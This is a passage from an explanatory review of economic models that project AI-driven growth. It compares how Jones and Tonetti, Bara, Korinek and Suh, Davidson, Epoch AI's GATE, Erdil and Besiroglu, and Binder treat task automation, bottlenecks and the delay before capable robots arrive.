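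They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They justified this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, are easy for machines, while tasks people do effortlessly, such as walking, are difficult for them.

For private business, these inputs give a b of about −0.1 percent a year and a g of at least 3.6 points. People have hardly become better at individual tasks, and nearly all TFP growth has come from machines. The gap is at least 3 points in every sector Jones and Tonetti studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. An earlier version, from January 2026, put the gap at 5 points or more.

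Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87 percent. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but people would still have done all the others, which would have limited output. The lost point is about half of the 2 percent annual growth in income per person. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) also gives the share as half in its summary of a talk by the two economists.

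These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines in private business improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and the explanation of past growth no longer holds. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They labelled the March version preliminary too.

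### The two simulations

In the forward-looking model, the economy spends a constant share of its output on research. Research produces new ideas, which get harder to find as ideas accumulate. In the main simulation, a 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4 percent more productive and people 0.5 percent more productive.

As machines improve, it pays to use them for more tasks, and the workers they displace move to the tasks that remain. Each of those tasks then gets more labour, which is how automation raises output even where machines can't yet help. While capital's share of income stays roughly constant, growth in income per person is approximately

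0.5 + x / (1 − σ),

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. (Jones and Tonetti also subtract about 0.6 points at the start for other influences, which fade over time.) With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.7, the result is a little over 2 percent a year. For growth of 10 percent, machines would have to take over almost 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, and for growth of 30 percent about a fifth of them.

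The baseline simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing, where the gap was 9.5 points. Jones calls this case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

The results have changed with each version. The most widely quoted figures, 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent in 2060, come from the January version. The May figures come from slides that Jones presented at Stanford.

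| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Baseline: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Fast case: annual growth in 2030 | not included | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Fast case: annual growth in 2040 | not included | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Fast case: income in 2040 as a multiple of trend | not included | 2.4 | 3.2 |

All these figures are per person. The model's population grows by 1 percent a year, so total GDP grows about one percentage point faster. In the March baseline, growth in GDP per person reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075.

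The trend in these comparisons is constant growth, not growth without AI. In the model, most growth would stop if automation stopped, so AI could be supplying part of the ordinary 2 percent growth as well as the acceleration above it. Jones raises this possibility when he suggests that electricity, engines and computers may have kept growth from slowing.

In the fast case, the simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year in the March version, about twice the rate the United States has actually had. Its dates are therefore better counted from the year in which machines across the economy begin to improve as fast as computers have. If that year were 2026, growth would reach 9.6 percent in 2046.

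Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities: machines take over all tasks by some date, people always keep 3 percent of them, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the first case growth explodes, and in the second it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. But in the baseline calibration, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

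In the third case, growth depends on how much an increase in output leads to further increases through research. Roughly, when output rises by 1 percent, the additional research eventually raises it by a further 0.95 percent in the baseline and 2.06 percent in the fast case. If the further increase is more than 1 percent, growth keeps accelerating until it explodes. The baseline is just below that threshold, so its growth would eventually level off, but at a rate of 19 percent a year and only after a very long time.

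Modest changes to the baseline's parameters give very different results. In Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, halving the automation rate lowers the feedback from 0.95 to about 0.6. Growth would then settle at 1.3 percent a year, lower than today. Raising σ to 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, pushes the feedback above 1, so growth would eventually explode even if AI only continued the past trend in automation. The baseline is therefore much weaker evidence about the next century than about the next few decades.

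### Unlimited software and unlimited cognitive work

Jones explains the slow acceleration with a simpler example. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. He calculates that if AI supplied unlimited free software, the country would be only 2 percent richer, because everything else would be as scarce as before.

The gain equals software's share of GDP only when σ is 0.5. At the paper's value of 0.3, the gain is 0.9 percent. The 2 percent share is also based on a narrow definition of software. It measures the output of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers who work for banks or carmakers. A wider definition would increase the gain, but the gain would still be small.

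In an essay published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026, Jones applies the same reasoning to all cognitive labour. According to Conversable Economist, he assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and finds that replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent. The ceiling formula gives the same result when σ is 0.2. It gives almost the same gain with the March paper's cognitive share of one third and σ of 0.3. With a half share and a σ of 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

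The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy, with ceilings again given as multiples of today's output.

| Share of inputs in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| 33% (cognitive labour, March paper) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 50% (cognitive labour, Jones's essay) | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 |
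| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |

This is why Jones argues that large gains can come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Even then, if σ is 0.2 or 0.3, output can rise to only a few times today's level while 5 percent of the economy still depends on people.

The examples with cognitive labour leave out the movement of displaced workers into other jobs. If all of them took up physical work in the March example, where cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each earn a third of income, the physical workforce would double and the gain would rise from 19 to about 48 percent. The simulations include this movement and assume that it happens instantly.

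### Late tasks instead of a robot date

Jones and Tonetti's model ranks all tasks in a single order, without distinguishing cognitive from physical ones. The order runs from tasks where machines have the greatest advantage over people to those where they have the least, and automation proceeds in that order. Unlike some models, it sets no year in which robots become available, so its only equivalent of a robotics lag is the time automation takes to reach the last tasks. If 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks are automated each year, halving the set takes about 40 years, compared with about 16 years at 4.2 percent, the historical rate in computer manufacturing.

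Physical tasks that need dexterity in unfamiliar surroundings would come late in this order, but much of the work that machines have already taken over was also physical, such as threshing grain and welding car bodies. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep a mixture of physical and cognitive tasks for at least several decades. These include caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class, playing professional sports, and negotiating a delicate business deal, which is cognitive work under most definitions. The simulations therefore can't show what would happen if AI automated all cognitive work before robots could do the remaining physical work. The calculation for cognitive labour does cover that situation, but it doesn't estimate when it would happen.

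Jones expects such tasks to last mainly on historical grounds. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more, because the job involves much besides reading scans.

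Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His argument is about how long the change takes, and the precedents support a long delay only if AI spreads through the economy much as earlier technologies did.

### The objection that robots will arrive by 2030

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks, and uses Jones and Tonetti's paper as an example. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor disputes the paper from the optimists' side. He or she finds much of Jones's account sensible but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast case.

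The disagreement is almost entirely about robots. The blogger expects them to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. People would then no longer be the weak links, so it would hardly matter how strongly human tasks limit output. The remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy.

Three claims support that date:

- AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned in one task to others. A trend fitted to the past century would miss this, and Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023.
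- The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown rapidly in tests by the research group METR, and the same pattern should hold for physical tasks.
- Robots' ability to learn is already comparable to people's, so what remains is mostly ordinary hardware engineering, along with more data and computing power.

The first claim is a valid criticism of the paper, because a model fitted to gradual automation can't predict a sudden change. The second claim is much less well supported, because METR's tests mostly involve work at a computer, where people who expect a long robotics lag would also predict rapid progress.

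The blogger also accepts that machines may never take over some tasks, perhaps dementia care and sports, but argues that growth doesn't depend on those tasks, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model it does. If people keep wanting human nurses and teachers, the Baumol effect will slow measured growth even as factories and power stations multiply. The elasticity would stop mattering only if people accepted robots in those jobs or were content to buy less of those services.

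If machines could do everything by 2030, a rough calculation with the model's numbers gives growth not far from what Bayesian Investor expects. Output would then equal the capital stock multiplied by its productivity. The economy invests 20 percent of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5 percent of that capital to wear each year, so the stock would at first grow by 3 percent a year. If machines also improved by about 4 percent a year, as at the start of the baseline, output would grow by 7 percent in 2030 and 11 percent in 2040. If they improved by 10 percent a year, as at the start of the fast case, output would grow by 13 percent in 2030 and 27 percent in 2040. Faster research would raise growth in both cases.

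## How models set the delay before robots arrive

Jones and Tonetti's model has no setting for when robots arrive, so it can't test Bayesian Investor's date of 2030. Other models tie automation to computing power, and in most of them machines can take over a task once there is enough of it. If physical tasks need more computing power than cognitive ones, the length of the robotics lag depends on how much more they need and how fast computing power grows.

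### Restrepo's model, which has no separate lag

Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Each task has a computing cost, which is the amount of computation that replaces one unit of human work. People and computers can both do a task, and their contributions simply add up:

work done = human labour + computation / computing cost

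Restrepo separates bottleneck work from accessory work. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding and sheltering people, either expands or becomes ever more valuable. Accessory work, perhaps fine dining or the arts, can stay the same size without limiting growth elsewhere. In the model, a finite amount of computation can do any task, so computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, although some people may still work alongside them. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. Wages can't exceed the value of the computation needed to do the worker's job, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

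Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a physical task requires, and where necessary he treats computing power as a combination of computation and energy. Physical tasks may require more computing power than cognitive ones, but he gives no figures for either, so his model implies no particular delay before robots arrive.

### Bara's 81 years

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives a numerical example with one cognitive and one physical task, which contribute equally to output. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21, or ten million times as many. The ratio reflects Moravec's paradox, that what people do effortlessly is hard for machines. Computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows 22 percent a year (a continuous rate of 0.2). The workforce supplies a billion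 hours a year.

Computers do all the cognitive work once they can match the entire workforce, which takes 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations a year. They reach that level in year 11.5. The same calculation for physical work gives 10^30 operations and year 92. The size of the workforce and the initial amount of computing power shift both dates equally, so they drop out of the lag:

robotics lag = ln(physical cost / cognitive cost) / growth rate of computing power = ln(10^7) / 0.2 = 81 years

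The two dates mean little by themselves, because changing Bara's inputs can move both by decades while the lag between them stays at 81 years. He puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations per second but then uses the same number as the total for a year, which has about 32 million seconds. He writes that he normalised the units to avoid this kind of inconsistency, but the number didn't change. Correcting the apparent slip moves both dates 86 years earlier, so computers would have taken over cognitive work 75 years ago and would start on physical work in about six years. Bara also sets the workforce at a billion hours, which is what 500,000 people work in a year. Using the 160 million workers in the United States instead moves both dates 29 years later.

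Changing the growth rate or the cost ratio does change the lag, as the table shows in years.

| Growth rate of computing power | Physical work costs 100 times as much | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Bara) | 23 | 46 | 81 |
| 0.35 (doubles every two years) | 13 | 27 | 47 |
| 0.8 (doubles every ten months) | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 1.39 (doubles every six months) | 3 | 7 | 12 |

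A growth rate of 0.2 for computing capacity is low by historical standards. By Restrepo's figures, world computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has grown another thousandfold since. Those are growth rates of about 0.26 and 0.38, which would give lags of 63 and 42 years.

Bara's compute ratio of 10 million is at the top of his own range. He cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 operations for a language model working on a reasoning task, and 10^15 to 10^18 per second for a robot handling objects or finding its way around. If both are rates per second, physical work takes between 100 and 10 million times as much computation as cognitive work. A ratio of 100 would shorten the lag to 23 years, even at his slow growth rate.

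The example also assumes that the computation needed for each kind of work stays constant, although better software reduces it. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computation computer-vision programs need for the same performance halves every 9 or 16 months. If the software for both kinds of work improved at the slower rate, the lag would fall from 81 to 22 years.

The model also leaves out the physical robots and counts only the computation that controls them. As a result, the economy has as many robots as it needs as soon as there is enough computing power to run them. Accounting for the robots themselves would lengthen the lag.

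Bara also considers physical tasks that machines can never do, for instance because of limits on energy or reaction time. If such a task is a bottleneck, the lag never ends. People would also keep doing a task forever if computing power stopped growing before there was enough to automate it.

### Growth during the lag

Between the two dates in Bara's example, computers do all the cognitive work (C) and people do all the physical work (P). He combines the two with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights, so output is C^0.5 × P^0.5. Cognitive work grows at a rate of 0.2 a year and physical work stays constant, so output grows at half that rate, or about 10 percent a year. Over 81 years, cognitive work grows about ten-million-fold and output grows by the square root of that, about 3,200-fold.

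On these assumptions, a growth rate of 0.8 gives a lag of only 20 years. Output grows by 49 percent a year over that period without any robots, but the total gain is the same.

Robots arrive in year 92, when it first becomes worthwhile to use computers for physical work. Growth then rises gradually from 10 towards 22 percent a year. Bara lists labour's share of income as zero by year 100, but Restrepo's equations still give 17 percent for that year.

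The steady 10 percent growth depends on σ being 1, because cognitive work then keeps earning half of all income however cheap it becomes. At σ = 0.5, output would nearly double in the twenty years after computers took over cognitive work, then rise only a few percent over the next forty. Physical work would become so scarce that using computers for some of it would be profitable after 40 years instead of 81. But there would be too little computing power for this to raise output much until shortly before year 92. In year 92, output would be four times its level in year 11.5, compared with 3,200 times at σ = 1.

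### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computation they require, and machines take over harder tasks as technology improves. In a footnote, they promise an extension that treats cognitive and physical tasks explicitly, but they only sketch it and don't calculate the results. They suggest that each type of worker, such as those in routine cognitive jobs, could have a separate distribution of task difficulty. They expect advances in robotics to affect non-routine manual jobs much as AI affects cognitive ones, which implies little or no lag. Two years later, Korinek and his colleagues at the Anthropic Institute left robots out.

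The main scenarios set a date for automating all tasks, 20 years away in one scenario and 5 years away in another. This range comes from a prediction Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. After full automation, growth settles at 18 percent a year, based on the assumed productivity of capital and people's willingness to save.

A robotics lag most resembles their "bout of automation" scenario, in which machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, perhaps because AI can do cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because many workers compete for the remaining tasks while capital is still scarce. By about year 9, the economy has built up enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages recover. The remaining tasks don't have to be physical, since laws and customs could also keep machines out of some jobs.

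The paper's equations give a rough version of the missing calculation. Machines start with 61 percent of tasks, and σ is 0.5. Suppose AI takes over half of the remaining tasks all at once, which stand in for cognitive work, and people keep the rest. Without new capital, output rises 31 percent and wages fall 57 percent. If investment continues until it is no longer profitable, the capital stock grows nearly fivefold, output reaches 3.5 times its initial level and wages triple.

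In this model, the length of the lag therefore affects wages more than output. With a long lag, workers in physical jobs have time to benefit from the additional capital. If robots took over the remaining tasks within a few years, wages would fall to about a third of their initial level and stay there, while output would grow even faster.

### A cap or a long tail of hard tasks

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, automation depends on the size of the largest AI training run so far, measured in effective computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms. Two settings specify how much effective computation AI needs to automate 20 percent and 100 percent of tasks. A forum post, *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, reruns the model with two changes that could represent slow robotics.

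One change permanently caps the share of tasks that AI can automate. The post justifies the cap by citing regulation and people's preference for human work, but the cap could equally represent robots never arriving.

| Highest share of tasks AI can automate | Peak growth of world output, percent a year | Years of growth above 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85 | no end |
| 90% | 60 | 34 |
| 80% | 44 | 14 |
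| 60% | 23 | 10 |
| 40% | 12 | 5 |
| 20% | 6 | 0 |

Epoch AI's remote share (34 percent of job tasks) and the Anthropic Institute's cognitive share (62 percent of workers) are close to the 40 and 60 percent rows. In this model, automating only cognitive work would therefore produce five to ten years of double-digit growth. Growth would peak below the usual threshold for explosive growth and then fall back.

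The other change is a long tail of tasks that AI can eventually do, but only with far more computation. The post gives robotics as an example, because researchers have not yet found strong scaling laws (regular improvements in performance as training runs get larger) there. The tail has two settings, the share of tasks in it and the extra computation needed to automate them all. Each cell in the table gives the peak growth rate and then the number of years between the first double-digit growth and full automation.

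| Share of tasks in the tail | 1,000 times more computation | 1 million times | 1 billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59%, 6 years | 59%, 9 years | 60%, 15 years |
| 30% | 56%, 8 years | 35%, 12 years | 35%, 24 years |
| 50% | 75%, 9 years | 45%, 16 years | 37%, 41 years |

With no tail, growth peaks at 109 percent and full automation takes 5 years. The first table's version without a cap should describe the same economy, but its growth peaks at 85 percent. The difference is probably because the post's author also changed how the model estimates the current level of automation, setting it to zero. If so, this technical choice about today's economy affects peak growth as much as some of the changes the author meant to test.

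Comparing the two tables suggests when growth is fastest. With 10 percent of tasks in the tail, growth peaks at about 60 percent however long the tail is, the same as with a permanent cap at 90 percent, so the peak probably comes before AI reaches the hard tasks. With half of tasks in the tail, growth peaks at 37 percent or more, well above the 12 to 23 percent that a cap near 50 percent would allow. In that case the peak must come while AI is automating the tail, up to four decades after growth first reaches double digits. If half of all work is physical, growth would therefore be fastest when robots arrive.

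These lags are much shorter than Bara's for the same difference in computation. At his growth rate, a billionfold increase in computing power takes 104 years. In Davidson's model it takes at most about 41, because part of the extra output pays for more chips and better algorithms. This may also be why the delay gets longer as the tail gets larger, since an economy with fewer easily automated tasks grows less in the meantime and has less to spend on computing.

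None of the tail settings estimates how hard robotics is. According to the post, full automation usually follows within ten years of the first double-digit growth if the computation required is within the range that AI researcher Ajeya Cotra considered reasonable in 2020.

### How GATE treats physical tasks

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model of the same type. It simulates how much the world would invest in AI if a single planner made the decisions, how quickly that investment would automate work, and how the extra output would fund more investment. Tasks differ only in how much computation it takes to automate them. Automation begins at one level of effective computation and finishes at a much higher one. Between those levels, every tenfold increase in effective computation automates the same share of tasks. The distance between them is called the FLOP gap, after floating-point operations,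 the usual unit of computation.

Physical tasks have no separate place on this scale. A user could treat them as the hardest half of tasks, and the robotics lag would then be the time needed to cross half of the FLOP gap. If the full gap is ten orders of magnitude, crossing half of it requires 100,000 times more computation. That takes about 8 years if effective computation doubles every six months and 58 years at Bara's rate. But a single scale can't represent requirements specific to robots, such as data from the physical world.

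Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction between cognitive and manual tasks is likely to be particularly important, because AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world. It left the distinction out of its model because including it would have made the model harder to solve and "highly speculative". There were no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or the production of robot labour.

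*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth of 30 percent a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These rates are high even though tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6.

Potlogea and Ho consider the default results too aggressive, including growth of 23 percent in 2027. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They therefore added three obstacles:

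- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors are unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three obstacles, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around the time AI can do everything.

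The 12 percent is the growth rate at one moment, while automation is still spreading and investors are preparing for more. It is not an estimate of growth during a robotics lag. If automation stopped at 40 percent and displaced workers stayed idle, the labour tasks together could contribute at most 2.2 times as much as before. Even if capital kept pace, output could rise only about 2.2-fold, which would take seven years at 12 percent growth. Growth would then slow until robots began taking over the remaining 60 percent.

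*GATE* does help with one of Bara's cases, in which computing power stops growing before machines can do physical work. It caps computing power at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, based on using 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Using Bara's figure for the computing that physical work requires, replacing the entire US workforce would take about 3 × 10^32 operations a year, so the cap is more than 600,000 times what is needed. Other shortages, such as chips or electricity, could stop growth in computing power much earlier.

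### Whether a long lag prevents explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu review the objection that growth won't be explosive because automation will take a very long time, as some tasks need far more computation or data than others. They name general-purpose robotics as a plausible cause of the delay. In their example, output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, an average of 12 percent a year, which is extremely fast but not explosive. To average 30 percent a year, the same rise would have to happen within 35 years.

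They find this objection one of the more convincing but think it is unlikely to be right, partly because the delay is probably too long. They found that full automation could plausibly need up to ten orders of magnitude more computation than AI needs to start affecting the economy. Larger budgets, better chips and better algorithms would all help to close that gap, so they think the slowest likely transition would take 30 to 40 years. However, their own threshold falls within that range, since a 10,000-fold rise averages 36 percent a year over 30 years but only 26 percent over 40.

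They also argue that average growth is misleading because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of today's tasks every year, σ is 0.5, automated work is practically free and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth starts at 2 percent a year and reaches only 4 percent when half the tasks are left. It passes 30 percent in the last decade before full automation.

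This argument depends on the pattern of automation as well as on σ. If machines instead take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, growth stays at about 2 percent. A robotics lag would follow neither pattern. AI might automate cognitive work within one decade, and robots might automate physical work within another decade much later. Growth would then be rapid in both decades and slow in between, and the lag would postpone explosive growth without preventing it. Preventing it would require each physical task to be hard to automate individually.

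The initial period of rapid growth could be explosive by itself only if cognitive work made up most of the economy. If σ = 0.5 and displaced workers move to other jobs, automating half of all tasks would quadruple output, which is growth of about 15 percent a year over a decade. For growth to average 30 percent over ten years, AI would have to automate at least 73 percent of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have little information on what share of tasks would remain for people.

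They also argue that feedback from output to research keeps growth accelerating if output rises by more than 0.68 percent for every 1 percent increase in all the inputs that investment can expand, such as machines and AI workers. At σ = 1, the rise in output for each 1 percent increase equals the share of income those inputs earn. With Jones and Tonetti's shares, capital and cognitive work together earn 67 percent, so growth would fall just short of the threshold while physical work still needed people. With the Anthropic Institute's shares, they earn 77 percent, and growth would accelerate without robots. If σ is below 1, the share falls as cognitive work becomes cheap, and any acceleration eventually stops.

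The cost of robots matters as well as their abilities. In a version of the model without technological progress, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000 to build and the economy saves 20 percent of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of computation at almost exactly $15,000 but leave out the cost of robot bodies. If half of AI workers needed a $20,000 robot, the average cost would rise to $25,000, and the economy would have to save 29 percent of its output to grow as fast. If each robot cost $100,000, their figure for a spot-welding machine, it would have to save 56 percent. They expect computing hardware to get cheaper, and robot prices could fall substantially as production expands.

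Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Which settings have evidence behind them

The past growth of computing power is the best-measured of these quantities, but the figure depends on which computing power is counted. Korinek and Suh cite data showing that the computation used to train leading AI systems doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Bara's formula uses the total capacity available for running AI, which has grown more slowly according to Restrepo's figures. Either rate could change over the decades the formula covers.

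The computation that physical work requires is much less certain. Bara calls his figures rough estimates, and the ranges he cites allow the ratio of computation for physical work to computation for cognitive work to vary by a factor of 100,000. His figure for physical work is about 280 times the 10^15 operations per second that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the entire human brain, although it is within the range that Restrepo gives. A large ratio isn't inevitable, because the human brain does both kinds of work. If AI needed as much computation as a brain for each kind, Bara's model would have no lag.

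The remaining settings are illustrations or judgements. Hinton's 5 to 20 years was a personal prediction about AI in general. The long tails of a thousand, a million and a billion times more computation are round numbers used to test a range, and so is Erdil and Besiroglu's 80 years. Their limit of 30 to 40 years is a judgement based on other researchers' models of AI progress.

Epoch AI says that its model's results depend on the settings and are not the organization's own forecasts, and that the exact numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. A reviewer whose comments Epoch AI published warned that some of the patterns might not hold if σ changed as AI improved.

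None of these models includes the cost of an hour of robot work, counting the machine, its maintenance and the computation that controls it. That may be the most useful measurement to add, because the robotics lag ends only when robot work costs less than hiring a person.

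## Whether cognitive AI would shorten the delay

Most projections do not model how AI could change the length of the robotics lag. Bara calculates the lag from a fixed ratio of computing costs, Kording and Marinescu hold the stock of machines constant, and the Anthropic Institute's model stops in 2030. But designing a robot, writing its control software and planning the factory that builds it are largely cognitive work. AI that could do all cognitive work could do these jobs, so the length of the lag would depend partly on the AI.

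### The case for a shorter lag

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025) open with a quotation arguing that robotics may take longer by default, but that once AI automates AI research, automated engineers would solve the remaining bottlenecks. Korinek's Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026), also places self-replicating robots "soon" after the fall in the value of cognitive work.

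Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work already demands real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He thinks hardware is not the obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them, so machines can do skilled physical work when something competent controls them. The machines don't need good hands either, since amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

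The step from remote work to robot control is the weakest part of this argument. An engineer who designs a gearbox at a desk doesn't use the skills needed to assemble it, so AI could learn her job without learning to handle objects. The argument is stronger if AI solves robot control by doing robotics research.

That is closer to the view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. It names control and cost as the two main barriers to capable robots. Better algorithms and larger AI systems would improve control, and mass production would lower costs. Solar panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If robot costs fell at the same rate, a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production would cut them by 97.5 percent.

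Scarce physical labour would add to the incentive to automate it. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, pay in non-cognitive jobs ends up a third higher than it would be without AI, which makes replacing those workers more valuable. The increase hardly matters for a very good robot, since Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks at today's wages.

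Higher wages matter more for mediocre robots. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to power and maintain, and replaces 1,000 hours of human work a year. If workers earn $30 an hour, the robot takes 20 years to pay for itself, probably longer than it would last. If they earn $40, it takes less than seven. A rise in wages for physical work could therefore create a market for robots that no one would buy today, and their makers would learn from building and repairing them.

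### People working under AI direction

People would have to build the first robot factories. Forethought expects AI systems to draw up the designs and manage the workers, so growth would start gradually and speed up as robots took over the work.

AI-directed labour could become important well before robots do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI system tells them what to do. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people would refuse.

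In the growth models, AI guidance through an earpiece would make it easier for displaced office workers to take physical jobs. Slow switching into those jobs is one factor that holds back GDP in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. The guidance would solve only part of that problem, because a worker who is told which wire to connect may still lack the necessary strength, practice or licence.

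This also weakens the wage argument. If AI can guide more people into physical work, physical wages rise less, and a mediocre robot takes longer to pay for itself. AI-directed labour would make the lag less costly but could also prolong it.

### Estimates of an industrial explosion

Forethought describes three stages. In the first, AI matches human researchers, and a century's worth of technological progress within ten years is then more likely than not. In the second, AI designs robots that people build. In the third, robots and automated factories produce more of themselves, and industrial output doubles every few years or even months.

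The last stage relies on present-day build times. New power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, excluding permits. In Forethought's example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and use 75 percent of their capacity to do so, which doubles their number about every two and a half years. A separate calculation assumes a $100,000 robot that does the work of five employees who each earn $50,000 a year, because it can work around the clock. After running costs, the robot pays for itself in under six months.

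Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives more detailed estimates. It uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and what equipment it needs. Binder calculates how fast these industries together could grow if they reinvested everything they produced and machines did all the work. The table assumes that plants run day and night, and adds his adjustments one at a time.

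| Assumption added | Growth, percent a year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 134 | 0.8 |
| Robots ($30,000 each) and computing cost money | 120 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 101 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes 1 month and buildings 6 months to become useful | 80 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 38 | 2.2 |

The percentages here are annual rates converted from the continuous rates in the series. The rate in the last row falls to 26 percent a year without day-and-night operation. The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, an economy that reinvested everything would double in about two years with plants used as much as they are now.

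The economy couldn't reach these rates at once, because it makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. The second part of the series uses energy production as a measure of the economy's size, since energy is the slowest of the essential sectors to expand. If plants run as they do today, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 1.9. Growth averages 17 percent a year during the first doubling, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth, and 44 percent during the second. The number of robots passes 20 million around year 4. Slower construction and lower saving can lengthen the first doubling to nearly seven years.

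These rates describe physical output and don't convert directly into GDP, and Binder doesn't try to convert them, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. He accepts that human services would become relatively expensive (the Baumol effect) but argues that this wouldn't stop factories from multiplying.

The series' main limitation is that its projections start when AI and robots can already do every job. It estimates how fast the economy could grow after the robotics lag, and the few years needed to build enough robots, but not when capable robots will exist. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly complained that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

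Binder does consider tasks that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. The same arithmetic gives a much lower limit during a robotics lag. If people still had to do all the work that the Anthropic Institute classes as non-cognitive, which employs 37.6 percent of workers, production could grow only 2.7-fold. With Epoch AI's figure of 66 percent, it could grow 1.5-fold. An industrial explosion therefore can't start until robots can do most physical work, though they don't have to do all of it.

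### Robots in 2026

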